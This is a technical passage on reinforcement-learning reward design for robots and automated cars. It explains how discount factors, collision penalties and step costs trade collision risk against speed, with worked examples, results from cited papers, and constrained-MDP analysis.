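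It is hard to know how close to 1 γ must be. In the two-route example, 1 − γ has to be smaller than about p/m. If the gap causes a collision once in a thousand trips instead of once in a hundred, γ has to exceed 0.9999, and for a one-in-a-million risk it has to exceed 0.9999999. A designer who does not know p cannot tell how large γ must be. Trying a few values may not settle the question either, because behaviour that stays the same between 0.99 and 0.999 may still change at 0.9999. Grand-Clément and Petrik construct environments with only two policies, whose ranking reverses any number of times as γ rises.

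Grand-Clément and Petrik also derive a discount factor that is always high enough, using the number of states, the size of the rewards and a common denominator of the transition probabilities. Because it covers the worst case, it can be much closer to 1 than necessary. If the short route takes one step and the safe route eleven, the example has 13 states and probabilities in hundredths. The formula then requires 1 − γ to be about 10^−1600, although 0.001 is enough.

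Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, improve on earlier bounds but need the same kind of information. They point out that no bound is possible without it. The gap illustrates this, since the required discount factor approaches 1 as p shrinks towards zero. They also cite environments with random transitions in which the necessary value of 1/(1 − γ) roughly doubles with every three added states.

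Raising the discount factor γ toward 1 also slows learning. According to Allamigeon and colleagues, the work required by some methods that learn without knowing the transition probabilities grows with the cube of 1/(1 − γ). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 would multiply that work by about a thousand.

### Trained agents that cut corners

A trained agent may take risks because its reward is wrong or because it failed to learn the best policy for that reward. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), which describes a teaching exercise, gives a clear example of the second problem. An agent can reach a pit in four steps or the goal in eight. With a reward of 5 for the pit, the agent ended up there in all ten training runs, even though the best policy for that reward goes to the goal. From the start, the goal is worth 6.38 and the pit about 4.0, and the pit becomes the better choice only when its reward exceeds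 7.774. The agent kept ending its episodes in the nearby pit, so it rarely learned what the goal was worth.

*C-STEP* (Daubt and Redder, 2026) reports the closest experiment to the two-route example. Daubt and Redder train a ball to roll through a maze with a short, narrow passage and a longer, wide one. The reward at each step is exp(−distance to the target), so the ball earns more per step when it is closer. A collision ends the episode but carries no separate penalty. The trained ball takes the narrow passage and collides more often. When Daubt and Redder multiply the reward by a measure of how much space the ball can still reach without a collision, the trained ball takes the wide passage.

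Daubt and Redder repeat the comparison with a simulated drone on 100 maps. With the plain reward, the drone succeeds on 82% of the maps and takes 6.56 seconds on average to clear the obstacle. The safest version takes about a second longer, at 7.63 seconds, but succeeds on 99%. Anyone who cares about the drone would accept the extra second. It is less clear whether the riskier flight is optimal under the plain reward, because they do not compute the best policy. Another version is slower than the safest one, at 7.77 seconds, and succeeds on only 92% of the maps, so not every difference is a trade of safety for speed.

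Hao's robot arm shows a subtler form of the same behaviour. The collision penalty is zero whether the arm is 1 mm or 50 mm from a pillar, but the step penalty lowers the return of every detour, so the best path runs close to the surface. Over 30 training runs, arms trained without the potential field passed the pillars at an average minimum distance of 9.6 mm. With the field, which penalises closeness before contact, the distance was 47.9 mm and the path was about 19% longer.

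At the pillar size used in training, the arm reached its goal without a collision in 92.5% of episodes without the field and 94.3% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Hao then widened the pillars from a radius of 30 mm to 55 mm, a change the arm had no way to sense. Safe success fell to 89.4% with the field but to 9.5% without it, because the arm without the field had learned a path that barely cleared the original pillars.

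Raising the collision penalty did not reliably help. Average clearance was 9.9 mm at 25 times the original penalty and 17.3 mm at 50 times. With the widest pillars, only one of ten arms at the lower penalty and two of ten at the higher one still succeeded safely at least half the time. The higher penalty did reduce collisions at the training size, from 6.5% to 1.0%, but it gave most arms little room for error in other conditions.

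### Rewards for automated driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) examine the rewards themselves, so their results don't depend on how well an agent learned. They reviewed 19 publications, studied ten in detail, and could calculate the relevant reward totals for nine. Their first test compares a car that stays parked with one that drives halfway to its destination and crashes. Seven of the nine rewards give the crash a higher total.

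Their second test looks for the crash rate at which setting out and staying parked score the same. In the plain summed reward without a step cost or discount, this happens when the probability of a crash is B/(B + C). Even with a penalty ten times the bonus, the car should set out as long as fewer than one trip in eleven ends in a crash. Knox and colleagues convert their results into kilometres per collision and compare them with human drivers. None of the nine rewards requires safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The most cautious one would still favour driving with a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager. (One of the nine comes from a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply.)

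These tests compare driving with not driving, so they do not directly measure how much risk a car would accept to arrive sooner. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer by observing a simulated car on a four-lane highway. A collision subtracts 1 from the car's reward. Driving at 30 m/s or more adds 0.4 per step, falling to zero at 20 m/s, and keeping to the right adds up to 0.1. Two and a half steps at 30 m/s therefore add as much reward as one collision subtracts.

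In Rachum and colleagues' example run, the car first learned to slow down and stay in the right-hand lane. Its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37 over the first million training steps and to 0.85 by four million. It then learned to speed up and had more collisions. Rachum and colleagues explain that the extra reward for speed outweighed the penalties. This is a single run with a simplified analysis, but the order of events supports their explanation, because the car had already learned to drive more safely before it sped up.

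Agents trained with a small collision penalty can still collide rarely. In *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play*, Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues (2025) trained simulated cars with a bonus of 1 for reaching the goal, a penalty of 0.75 for each collision, and no step cost. In the two-route example at γ = 0.99, an agent with these weights would accept about 55 collisions per thousand trips to save ten steps. Yet on 10,000 new traffic scenes, 99.81% of the cars reached their goals and 0.44% collided.

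The exchange rate measures how much risk an agent would accept to save a given amount of time, and these cars probably had little time to save. Each scene came from recorded traffic in which a human driver had reached the same goal within nine seconds, so a workable route almost always existed. A collision rate of 0.44% per nine-second scene means about one collision every 34 minutes, or every 57 km at a steady 100 km/h. Cornelisse and colleagues cite one crash per 24,800 km for human drivers in San Francisco, although their own count includes every contact between two vehicles.

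### Crashing to stop the costs

The step-cost formula also covers an agent that crashes on purpose. Suppose the "short route" leads straight into a table, so p = 1, and ends m steps before the robot could have reached the mat. The robot takes it when mc > B + C, meaning the step costs it avoids exceed the bonus and the penalty together. In the Frozen Lake variant, this happens when the goal is more than 20 steps further away than the nearest hole. The shortest path across that 8 × 8 grid takes only 14 moves, but jumping into a hole could be optimal if the ice is slippery enough to make the expected journey much longer.

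Discounting alone never makes a certain crash worthwhile. With p = 1, the penalty threshold is −γ^m, which is below zero, so no penalty is small enough. The agent would choose a certain crash only to escape a continuing negative reward.

*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives an exact example with four states. Each step has a reward of −1, the unsafe state is one step from the start, and the goal is two steps away. If the penalty for entering the unsafe state is no larger than for an ordinary step, the agent loses at most 1 by going there and 2 by going to the goal, so the best policy always enters the unsafe state. The agent goes to the goal only if the penalty for entering the unsafe state is greater than 2. If the last step to the goal sometimes leaves the agent in place, the expected journey is longer, so the penalty has to be larger. The example involves no training,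 so poor learning cannot explain the result.

*ReBound* (2026), a paper on training cars to drive without constant resets, shows where this problem enters the learning rule. When a collision ends the episode, the program sets the value of the next state to zero. If it predicts mostly penalties for continuing, zero is the higher value, so it learns to favor the collision. The same thing happened with Weihing and Eivazi's robot arm under a heavier acceleration penalty.

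### When the trade is wanted

People also accept some risk to save time. They drive faster when they are late, and few would double the length of a journey to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of a scratched bumper. A robot that never accepted such risks might be useless. Under reading 5, the short route is correct whenever it meets the required probability of success.

Knox and colleagues agree that trading one real goal against another can be desirable. In their example, a car that saves fuel might accelerate less, even when accelerating would prevent a collision. But they argue that if the reward weights fuel correctly, this tradeoff should have almost no effect on collisions, because avoiding a collision is worth so much more than saving fuel.

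This is a good defence of an exchange rate that someone has chosen, but there is little sign that anyone chose the rate in most of the rewards described here. Knox and colleagues closely studied the work of ten author teams. Eight explained how they had designed their rewards, and all eight had adjusted them by trial and error until the agent behaved satisfactorily. The discount factor often has even less to do with risk. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that in some applications it serves only to make the algorithm converge or to reduce the noise in its estimates. Hao's value of 0.99 is the software's default. A designer of automated cars could not simply look up an acceptable rate either. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds that no existing safety standard defines safety in a way that a reward for driving could use.

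The rate can also change without anyone intending it. Suppose the robot chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, with γ = 0.99 and a collision penalty equal to the bonus. It accepts 48 collisions per thousand trips to save one second, or ten steps. If an engineer shortens the interval to 0.05 seconds to make the robot react faster but leaves γ unchanged, one second becomes 20 steps, and the robot accepts 91 collisions per thousand trips to save it.

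## How large the collision penalty should be

A designer whose robot cuts corners can raise the collision penalty. But a robot that stands still never collides, so if the penalty is too large, standing still scores better than any route with some risk. In some rooms, no penalty is both large enough to stop the corner-cutting and small enough to keep the robot moving.

### Two starting places

Suppose γ = 0.99, there is no step cost, and the robot can wait indefinitely. From one starting place, it can go through a gap, where it collides 1% of the time, or take a detour that is ten steps longer and always succeeds. By the two-route formula, the robot takes the detour only if C/B is above about 8.6.

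From another starting place, only one route leads to the mat. It succeeds with probability 0.85 and otherwise ends in a collision, on the step when the robot would have arrived. Waiting for ever scores 0, so the robot sets out only if

0.85 × B − 0.15 × C > 0, or C/B < 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.7.

Under reading 2 (highest reach-avoid probability), the robot should take the detour from the first place and set out from the second. This requires a ratio both above 8.6 and below 5.7, so no single penalty works for both places. The same is true of reading 4, which also prioritizes the probability of success.

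| Penalty ÷ bonus | From the first place | From the second place |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | gap, 99% success | sets out, 85% success |
| 7 | gap, 99% success | stays, 0% success |
| 12 | detour, 100% success | stays, 0% success |

At a ratio of 7, the robot behaves wrongly from both starting places. If half of all runs start from each place, raising the ratio from 3 to 12 reduces the overall success rate from 92% to 50%.

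The numbers are not special. If the gap causes a collision with probability p, the detour takes m extra steps, and the only route from the second place succeeds with probability q, the two requirements contradict each other whenever

p ≤ (1 − q) × (1 − γ^m).

Here the right-hand side is about 0.014. For any detour and any q below 1, a small enough collision risk in the gap produces the conflict. Raising γ to 0.999 removes the conflict in this room, but it returns if the gap's collision risk falls below about 0.15%.

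A step cost penalizes waiting, but it does not help as long as there is also a discount. Subtracting c on every step until the run ends is equivalent to subtracting c on every step for ever and adding back the value of all the later deductions, γc/(1 − γ), on the run's last step. The robot receives this added amount whether it arrives or collides, so the step cost acts like a larger bonus and a smaller penalty. With a step cost of 1% of the bonus, the added amount is 0.99B, so the effective bonus is 1.99B and the effective penalty is C − 0.99B. Their ratio would still have to be both above 8.6 and below 5.7, which is impossible.

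The designer could also reduce the penalty for hitting the tables near the second starting place. But choosing that penalty requires knowing how risky each route is, so the reward would no longer be portable. Under reading 3 with a collision limit of 1%, however, the robot should stay where it is, because its only route exceeds the limit.

### When the robot can avoid every collision

The penalty had an upper limit because there was a place where the robot could reach the mat only by risking a collision. Without randomness (reading 1), each route either always works or never does, so the penalty can be as large as the designer likes. The designer still has to find out how large it needs to be.

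Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) give a formula for this case in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*. They illustrate the difficulty with a car moving too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. The car has not hit anyone yet, but no action can now prevent a collision. They call such a state irrecoverable and assume that a collision follows within H steps of entering it. For the car, H is the number of steps it needs to brake to a stop.

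Suppose that ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and that after a collision the agent pays K on every step for ever. An action that leads to an irrecoverable state earns at most r_max for H steps and then −K on each later step, for a total of

[r_max × (1 − γ^H) − K × γ^H] / (1 − γ).

After a safe action, the agent can stay safe for ever and earn at least r_min on every step, or r_min/(1 − γ) in total. The safe action is therefore always better if

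K > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

A penalty of K on every step from the collision onward is equivalent to a single penalty of K/(1 − γ) at the collision. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, this single penalty has to exceed about 10.6 if a collision follows within 10 steps, 173 if it can take 100 steps, and 15,000 if it can take 500. It has to grow exponentially with the delay because the agent discounts later collisions more heavily. If rewards lie between −1 and 0 instead, the penalty for a collision within 10 steps rises to about 111, because a safe agent might lose 1 on every step forever and a collision has to be worse than that.

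Thomas and colleagues use the formula in a learning program that recalculates the penalty from the smallest and largest rewards it has received so far. The program also learns to predict the robot's movements and trains on these predictions. They tested it on four simulated walking or hopping robots, counting a fall, or in one case the head touching the ground, as a safety violation. It performed about as well as several other safe learning methods, with far fewer violations. They set H to 10, which worked slightly better than 5.

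*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a more general result for systems without randomness. If every unavoidable failure happens within some fixed time, then some finite penalty makes every optimal policy safe from all states where safety is possible. Those policies also earn as much reward as any safe policy can. Any larger penalty gives the same behaviour, because a safe robot never incurs it.

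One of Massiani and colleagues' examples is a robot on a shelf. It loses 1 per unit of time until it reaches the far end, but if it drives off the near edge, it gains 1 per unit of time until it hits the floor and breaks. If discounting reduces rewards to 37% of their value after one unit of time, the penalty for breaking has to exceed 4.4 when the fall takes one unit, and about 295 when it takes five. They conclude that it is better to apply the penalty as soon as failure becomes unavoidable. In this example, that is when the robot drives off the edge, and a penalty there can be much smaller than one for hitting the floor.

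The size of the penalty also depends on the rest of the reward. In another example, a satellite has to settle at a fixed distance from a planet. With a reward of 1 for being at rest at that distance and 0 elsewhere, the satellite needs no penalty, because it can reach the target from every state where it can avoid failure. Two changes meant to make learning easier, like the distance terms for the robot arms, make a penalty necessary. Rewarding the satellite for being close to the right distance, whatever its speed, raises the required penalty to 111, because the satellite can collect some of that reward on its way to a crash. Discouraging speed and use of the thruster raises it to 136, because staying safe then lowers the reward.

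The proof assumes exact values, so it does not cover a neural network's estimates, and it does not cover random dynamics either. Massiani and colleagues expect a similar result when some policy can avoid failure whatever happens. Where no such policy exists, as at the second starting place, they expect penalties to make the resulting behaviour worse.

### When some collisions are unavoidable

*ROSARL*, the 2023 paper with the four-state example, addresses random outcomes directly. Nangue Tasse and colleagues look for a penalty that makes every optimal policy minimise the probability of entering an unsafe state, whatever the other rewards are. Their answer uses two properties of the environment. The diameter is the longest expected time to the end of a run, under any policy that is certain to finish. The controllability is the smallest non-zero difference that a choice between such policies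 can make to the probability of ending safely. The 2023 version gives the threshold as

(highest reward − lowest reward) × diameter / controllability.

A penalty above the threshold is enough because the riskier of two policies then loses more from collisions than it can gain from other rewards. If two policies differ in collision probability, they differ by at least the controllability, so the riskier one loses at least the penalty times the controllability. The other rewards can make up for at most the difference between the highest and lowest reward, times the diameter. This second bound requires the range of rewards to include 0, since the runs may differ in length.

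In the four-state chain, each step has a reward of −1 and the goal is two steps away, so the diameter is 2. The controllability is 1 because, without randomness, a policy either always or never ends safely. If we count the reward of 0 after the run ends, the formula gives 1 × 2 / 1 = 2, the same threshold as the direct calculation. If the last step to the goal fails half the time and leaves the agent in place, the agent takes three steps on average to reach the goal, and both calculations give 3.

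The 2023 version also contains the stronger claim that with any penalty below the threshold, the optimal policy is unsafe for all rewards. A small change to the chain gives a counterexample. Suppose the agent receives 1 for entering the goal and −0.01 for every other step. The formula then gives a threshold of 1.01 × 2 / 1 = 2.02. But the optimal policy is safe even with no penalty, because going to the goal returns 0.99 and entering the unsafe state returns 0.

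The threshold can also be far higher than necessary. One case is the two-route example with no discount, a bonus of 1, a step cost of 0.01 and a short route of one step. The rewards span a range of 1, the safe route takes 11 steps, and the routes' collision probabilities differ by 0.01. The formula gives a penalty of 1,100, although any penalty above 9 is enough.

In a 2024 version, Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove lower and upper bounds on the smallest sufficient penalty, rather than claiming an exact value as they did earlier. They also show that estimating this penalty accurately is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

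These results do not contradict the example of the two starting places. They compare only policies that are certain to finish, while the robot in that example may wait forever. If it had to end every run, it would set out from the second place under any penalty.

In the experiments, the agent estimates the penalty while it learns the task. In one test, it starts next to lava on a grid and sometimes slips. When the slip probability is zero, a fairly small penalty is enough to keep it out of the lava consistently. As the probability rises towards 0.5, the agent learns a larger penalty and takes a longer, safer path, but it still falls in more often because it starts next to the lava. In a simpler environment with a single pillar, more slipping has little effect on the failure rate.

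The most demanding test uses Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals among hazards. Nangue Tasse and colleagues ended the run at any contact with a hazard. They compared their learned penalty with a standard learning algorithm and with two methods that try to keep collisions below a limit, which they set to zero. These three methods collected more reward but failed often, while the learned penalty greatly reduced failures. Earlier work usually gave the two limit-based methods a looser limit, such as 25, so the zero limit may understate how well they can perform. The learned penalty's lower reward is also not clearly a disadvantage, because this task rewards progress towards the goal as well as arrival.

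Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026), in *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, use a simpler rule. The agent keeps track of the lowest and highest values it has estimated for any state, and the difference becomes the penalty. The rule needs no tuning and works with any learning algorithm, and in their experiments agents learned safe behaviour in complex simulated control tasks. It would not solve the problem of the two starting places, however. With no step cost, every true value there lies between 0 and B, so accurate estimates give a penalty no larger than the bonus. The robot would set out from the second place but still go through the gap from the first. (Other methods raise or lower the penalty during training to meet a collision limit, though Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, note that the correction often comes late.)

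### Learning from rare, large penalties

Even when a large penalty makes the right policy optimal, it can make that policy harder to find, because a robot collides often when it starts learning. If the penalty is ten times the bonus, the robot breaks even at one collision in eleven trips, as the parked car did. A new robot that succeeds only half the time therefore scores better by staying at the door, where it gets no more practice, and it may never reach the 99% success rate that a trained robot could achieve.

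A penalty for rare events also makes the returns very noisy. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) considers a car whose return is −r if it has an accident and between −1 and 1 otherwise. If accidents happen with probability p, they reduce the expected return by pr. When pr is much smaller than 1, the car can make up for this loss, for example by overtaking successfully more often. To keep the accident probability down to p, r therefore has to be much larger than 1/p.

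The variance of the return R is E[R²] − (E[R])². Accidents alone contribute pr² to the first term. The mean is at most pr + (1 − p) in size, so

Var(R) ≥ pr² − (pr + 1 − p)².

When p is small and r is at least 1/p, this is approximately pr². For example, with p = 0.001 and r = 10,000, the variance is at least 99,879. Estimating the average return with a standard error of 0.1 then takes about ten million runs. Without the large penalty, all returns would lie between −1 and 1, so 100 runs would be enough.

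This noise affects policy gradient methods, a common way to train robots. For each run, the program multiplies the return by a term that depends on the robot's actions, and it uses the average of these products to adjust the policy. A single accident can outweigh thousands of ordinary runs, whether or not the actions in that run caused it. Dividing all rewards by 10,000 would not help, because it would shrink the differences between good and mediocre driving just as much.

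A common way to reduce such noise is to subtract a typical return, called a baseline, from each run's return. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this does not solve the problem, because the program would have to estimate the baseline from the same rare accidents. They also point out that, whatever the penalty, if accidents happen with probability p, a program needs about 1/p runs on average to encounter one. For p = 10⁻⁹, the level they mention for cars, that is a billion runs. They therefore leave safety out of the reward. In their system, the learned part decides what the car should try to do, such as overtake or give way, and a separate planner finds a path that satisfies fixed safety rules.

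The problem is milder for robots that collide more often. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also found that larger penalties lengthen training. Massiani and colleagues suggest using the smallest sufficient penalty, although they acknowledge that a designer often cannot calculate it.

### Dead ends in planning

Researchers in automated planning, where the program is usually given the transition probabilities, met the same dilemma in a different form. They call a state a dead end if no policy can reach the goal from it. A robot whose run has ended in a crash is in a dead end, as is one that has locked itself in a cupboard. When dead ends are unavoidable, minimising the expected cost of reaching the goal no longer works, because every policy has some chance of never reaching it, which makes its expected cost infinite.

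Kolobov and colleagues show that the obvious fix, a finite penalty F for entering a dead end, can give odd results. Suppose F is 100, and a state has only one action, which costs 1.01, reaches the goal 1% of the time and otherwise leads to a dead end. The expected cost is 1.01 + 0.99 × 100 = 100.01, so the state counts as worse than a dead end even though the agent can still reach the goal. To avoid this, they let the agent give up at any time for the same penalty F.

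This also removes the conflict between the two starting places. Standing still now costs as much as a collision, so raising F does not make it more attractive. The expected total cost is

F × (1 − P(success)) + the expected cost of the steps taken.

Minimising this is the same as maximising F × P(success) minus the step costs. In the summed reward, F is a goal bonus, there is no separate collision penalty or discount, and the robot can end the run at any time without penalty. A designer who wants the highest probability of success should therefore raise the bonus relative to the step cost and leave the collision penalty at zero. From the first place, the robot takes the detour once the bonus exceeds 1,000 step costs, because a 1% higher chance of the bonus then outweighs the ten extra steps. From the second, it sets out once 85% of the bonus exceeds the expected step costs. A large enough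 bonus satisfies both conditions. This would not work with a discount, because ten steps of delay would reduce the bonus by the same percentage however large it was.

Kolobov and colleagues argue that there is always a finite value of F above which every optimal policy has the highest possible probability of success. With a smaller F, an optimal policy can be much less likely to succeed. In their example, one action costs 3 and always reaches the goal, while another costs 1 and reaches it half the time. At F = 4, both have an expected cost of 3, so a program might return either one.

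They also state that above this value the optimal policies are exactly those of reading 4, with the same rule for breaking ties. This is not always true, because the sum includes the steps of failed runs and their version of reading 4 does not. Suppose two routes both succeed 90% of the time. The first takes 35 steps when it succeeds and otherwise fails on the first step. The second succeeds in 20 steps in 80% of runs, and in the other 20% it takes 100 steps and succeeds half the time. Successful runs average about 29 steps on the second route, so it is the better route under reading 4. But over all runs the first route averages about 32 steps and the second 36, so the first has the better sum for every F. *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends* proposes a criterion that also puts the probability of success first but includes the cost of reaching dead ends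 when breaking ties. For most robots the difference is probably minor.

Choosing F is harder, and Kolobov and colleagues know of no principled method, though they report that a guess usually works. On 21 standard planning problems, F = 500 always gave a policy optimal under both criteria, and finding that policy was at least ten times faster than solving the lexicographic version directly. But the necessary value depends on the smallest difference in success probability that matters. If the gap caused a collision once in 100,000 trips, the bonus would have to exceed a million step costs for the robot to take the ten-step detour.

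Such a large bonus would also make wasted time harder for a learning program to detect. On a route that succeeds 85% of the time, with a bonus of 1,000 step costs, chance alone gives the return a standard deviation of about 357 step costs. Estimating the average return to within ten step costs would take almost 1,300 runs.

Some designers do want to trade success against cost. Roche, Watanabe and Chanel object that tuning a failure penalty gives an operator only implicit control over the balance between safety and efficiency. Freire, Delgado and Reis (2019), in *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability*, use a criterion called GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), which scores a run by a decreasing function of its total cost and adds a fixed amount if the run reaches the goal. Any run that reaches the goal ranks above any run that does not, whatever their costs.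 Because the best action can depend on the cost already accumulated, a policy that considers only the current state may not be optimal.

Even so, Freire and colleagues note that the best policy under GUBS does not always have the highest probability of success. Ranking every successful run above every failed one does not determine how to compare policies that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail.

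### A positive return for every success

Some designers of summed rewards rely on a similar ranking of runs. Paul, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent Path Finding for Timed Tasks using Evolutionary Games*, train groups of robots to reach goals on a grid within T steps, as quickly as possible and without collisions. They choose the weights so that, in the notation used here,

B ≥ C > c × T.

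The bonus for reaching the goal is at least as large as the collision penalty, and the penalty exceeds the total step costs a robot can incur. The paper states that a positive return therefore means the robot reached its goal in time without a collision.

If the arrival reward B equals the collision penalty C, a robot that never arrives and one that collides before arriving both have negative returns. The second gets B − C = 0, minus its step costs. But the condition allows B to be larger than C. With B = 20, C = 11, c = 0.1 and T = 100, a robot that collides once and arrives after 20 steps scores 20 − 11 − 2 = 7. Ending the run at the first collision would prevent this.

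Even with equal weights, the robot still trades collisions for time. Let B and C be 1, c be 0.009 and T be 100. Every successful run now scores at least 0.1 and every failed run scores less than 0. Suppose the robot can go through a gap in 20 steps with a 4% chance of a collision, or take a certain route in 30 steps. The expected returns are

gap: 0.96 × 1 − 0.04 × 1 − 20 × 0.009 = 0.74

certain route: 1 − 30 × 0.009 = 0.73.

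The robot goes through the gap and collides 40 times in a thousand trips. The sign of the return separates successful runs from failed ones, but the expected return also depends on how far apart their returns are. Arriving ten steps earlier adds 0.09 to the return in 96% of runs, which outweighs the much larger loss in the 4% that collide.

In an environment without randomness, a fixed policy produces the same run every time from a given start, so the weights do what Paul and colleagues intend. In a random environment, a designer can still use the weights as a rough check on a trained robot. Since no successful run scores more than B and no failed run scores above 0, the probability of success is at least the average return divided by B. For the robot that goes through the gap, this lower bound is 74%, and the true rate is 96%.

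## Why a limit on collision probability is not a penalty

Designers often adjust a collision penalty to reach a target rate, such as one collision per hundred trips. Reading 3 instead sets that rate as a limit and maximises the reach-avoid probability among policies that stay within it. A larger penalty makes the robot collide less often, but it doesn't follow that every limit corresponds to some penalty.

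This fails even in the room with five behaviours. With a bonus of 1, a collision penalty of C, no step cost and no discount, the brisk wall route scores 0.97 − 0.03C, and the cautious behaviour, which stops for good whenever someone comes near, scores 0.90. The robot takes the wall route if C is below about 2.3 and behaves cautiously if C is above that, so its collision probability is either 3% or 0%. Under a 1% limit, the robot could do better by choosing between the two at random at the door. If it takes the wall route on one trip in three and behaves cautiously on the others, it collides on exactly 1% of trips and arrives on 92.3%, compared with 90% if it always behaves cautiously. No penalty makes this random mix score higher than both of the behaviours in it.

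### A second reward function

The standard model for such problems is the constrained Markov decision process. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) explains that it differs from an ordinary Markov decision process in having several reward functions. One sets the objective, and the others restrict which policies are allowed. Reading 3 needs two: a reward of 1 for entering the target set and a separate count of 1 for entering the failure set. If both sets are absorbing and there is no discount, the expected sums are the probabilities of arrival and collision.

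The usual way to solve such a problem is the Lagrangian method, which moves the limit into the objective:

P(target first) − λ × (P(failure first) − d).

Here d is the collision limit, and the number λ ≥ 0 is called a multiplier. Since λd does not depend on the policy, maximising this expression is the same as maximising the summed reward with a bonus of 1, a collision penalty of λ and no step cost. The method therefore turns the limit into a penalty, but the learning program chooses its size. It trains a policy for the current penalty, measures the collision rate and applies the update

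λ ← max(0, λ + η × (collision rate − d)),

where η is a small step size. The penalty rises while the robot collides too often and falls otherwise. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, recommend this over choosing weights by hand, which they say can be as hard as the learning problem itself.

### A ramp the robot can keep trying

Omidi and colleagues give a three-state example in which no penalty works. Suppose the robot stands at the foot of a slippery ramp, with the mat at the top and a table beside it. On each attempt, it slides back to the start with probability 0.9, reaches the mat with probability 0.09 and hits the table with probability 0.01. It can also wait, which leaves it where it is. If it keeps trying, it eventually reaches the mat with probability 0.9 and hits the table with probability 0.1.

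Suppose the collision limit is 9%. A stationary policy tries with the same probability q at every step. If q is zero, the robot never collides, but it never arrives either. If q is positive, the robot eventually leaves the foot of the ramp, and its probability of hitting the table is 0.01q / 0.1q = 0.1, which is over the limit. A smaller q delays the outcome but doesn't change this probability. The only stationary policy that meets the limit is therefore the one that never tries, and its reach-avoid probability is zero.

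The robot does far better if it chooses randomly once, at the start. With probability 0.9 it decides to keep trying, and otherwise it never tries. Overall, it arrives with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and collides with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which just meets the limit.

| Policy | Arrives | Collides | Return, C = 5 | Return, C = 9 | Return, C = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never try | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
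| Always try | 90% | 10% | 0.40 | 0 | −0.30 |
| Lottery | 81% | 9% | 0.36 | 0 | −0.27 |

With a bonus of 1 and no discount, always trying is the best policy if the penalty is below 9, and never trying is best if it is above 9. At exactly 9, every policy scores zero, because the ramp produces nine arrivals for each collision whatever the robot does. The lottery is then optimal, but so are infinitely many other policies, including always trying, which breaks the limit.

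Omidi and colleagues use this construction to prove that the gap between the best policy and the best stationary policy can come arbitrarily close to 1. If only one in a hundred completed runs ends at the table, rather than one in ten, and the limit is 0.99%, the lottery succeeds with probability 0.98 and stationary policies still score zero. The example is extreme because always trying exceeds the limit by only 0.01 percentage points, and a designer who saw these figures would probably relax the limit.

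Omidi and colleagues point out that a policy that depends on the state and the time can give the same probabilities, so the robot does not have to remember the result of a draw. Under this policy, the robot on the original ramp tries with probability 90% at the first step and, if it is still at the bottom, slightly under 50% by the 22nd.

### Penalties select corners

Both examples follow from geometry. Suppose we plot each policy as a point, with its collision probability on the horizontal axis and its reach-avoid probability on the vertical axis. Choosing randomly between two policies, with suitable odds, gives any point on the line segment between them. With finitely many states and actions, the attainable points therefore fill a region with straight edges, and deterministic stationary policies lie at its corners.

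Policies with the same return under a penalty C lie on a line of slope C. Maximising the return means moving this line up as far as it can go while still touching the region, which normally leaves it touching at a corner. A collision limit is a vertical line, and the best point on it can lie anywhere along an upper edge. The points between that edge's corners are optimal under a penalty only when C equals the edge's slope, and then every point on the edge has the same return. The ramp has one such edge, with slope 9. In the room, the edge between the cautious behaviour and the wall route has slope 2.3.

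More elaborate Markov rewards have the same problem, because any discounted Markov reward has an optimal policy that is stationary and deterministic. On the ramp, the only such policies are always trying and never trying. A constrained problem may instead require randomness or memory, and more general theorems on Markov rewards show that this also applies to other constrained objectives. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) shows that, for tasks with a time limit, an optimal policy can make a single random choice between two deterministic policies, each of which uses only the current state, the time and one bit recording whether the run has been safe so far.

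How much a designer loses by using a penalty depends on how far apart the corners are. Omidi and colleagues test this with a simulated ship that has to reach a port without hitting an island or the riverbanks, but can also anchor safely in shallow water. With a required safety level of 65%, the limit has no effect, and the ship arrives in 66.9% of runs. At 85%, it arrives in 40.1% and anchors permanently in 44.9%. At 95%, it arrives in 8.3% and anchors in 86.7%.

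They compare their optimal policy with a stationary one derived from the same calculation. Over twelve safety levels, the optimal policy's reach-avoid probability is between 0% and 16% higher in relative terms. The difference is largest at a required safety level of 93.2%, where the probability is 16.0% for the optimal policy and 13.8% for the stationary one. Using the stationary policy loses much less here than on the ramp, and other stationary policies might do better still.

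### Discounts and starting places

Discounting appears to remove the need for memory. Szepesvári shows that when the objective and the constraint are both discounted sums, each distribution of starting states has an optimal stationary policy, although that policy may need to choose actions at random.

On the ramp, however, a limit on the expected discounted collision count no longer limits the collision probability. With γ = 0.99, a robot that tries with probability 0.83 at each step has an expected discounted collision count of 0.09. It meets the limit but still hits the table in 10% of runs. Waiting delays collisions, and the discount gives later collisions less weight.

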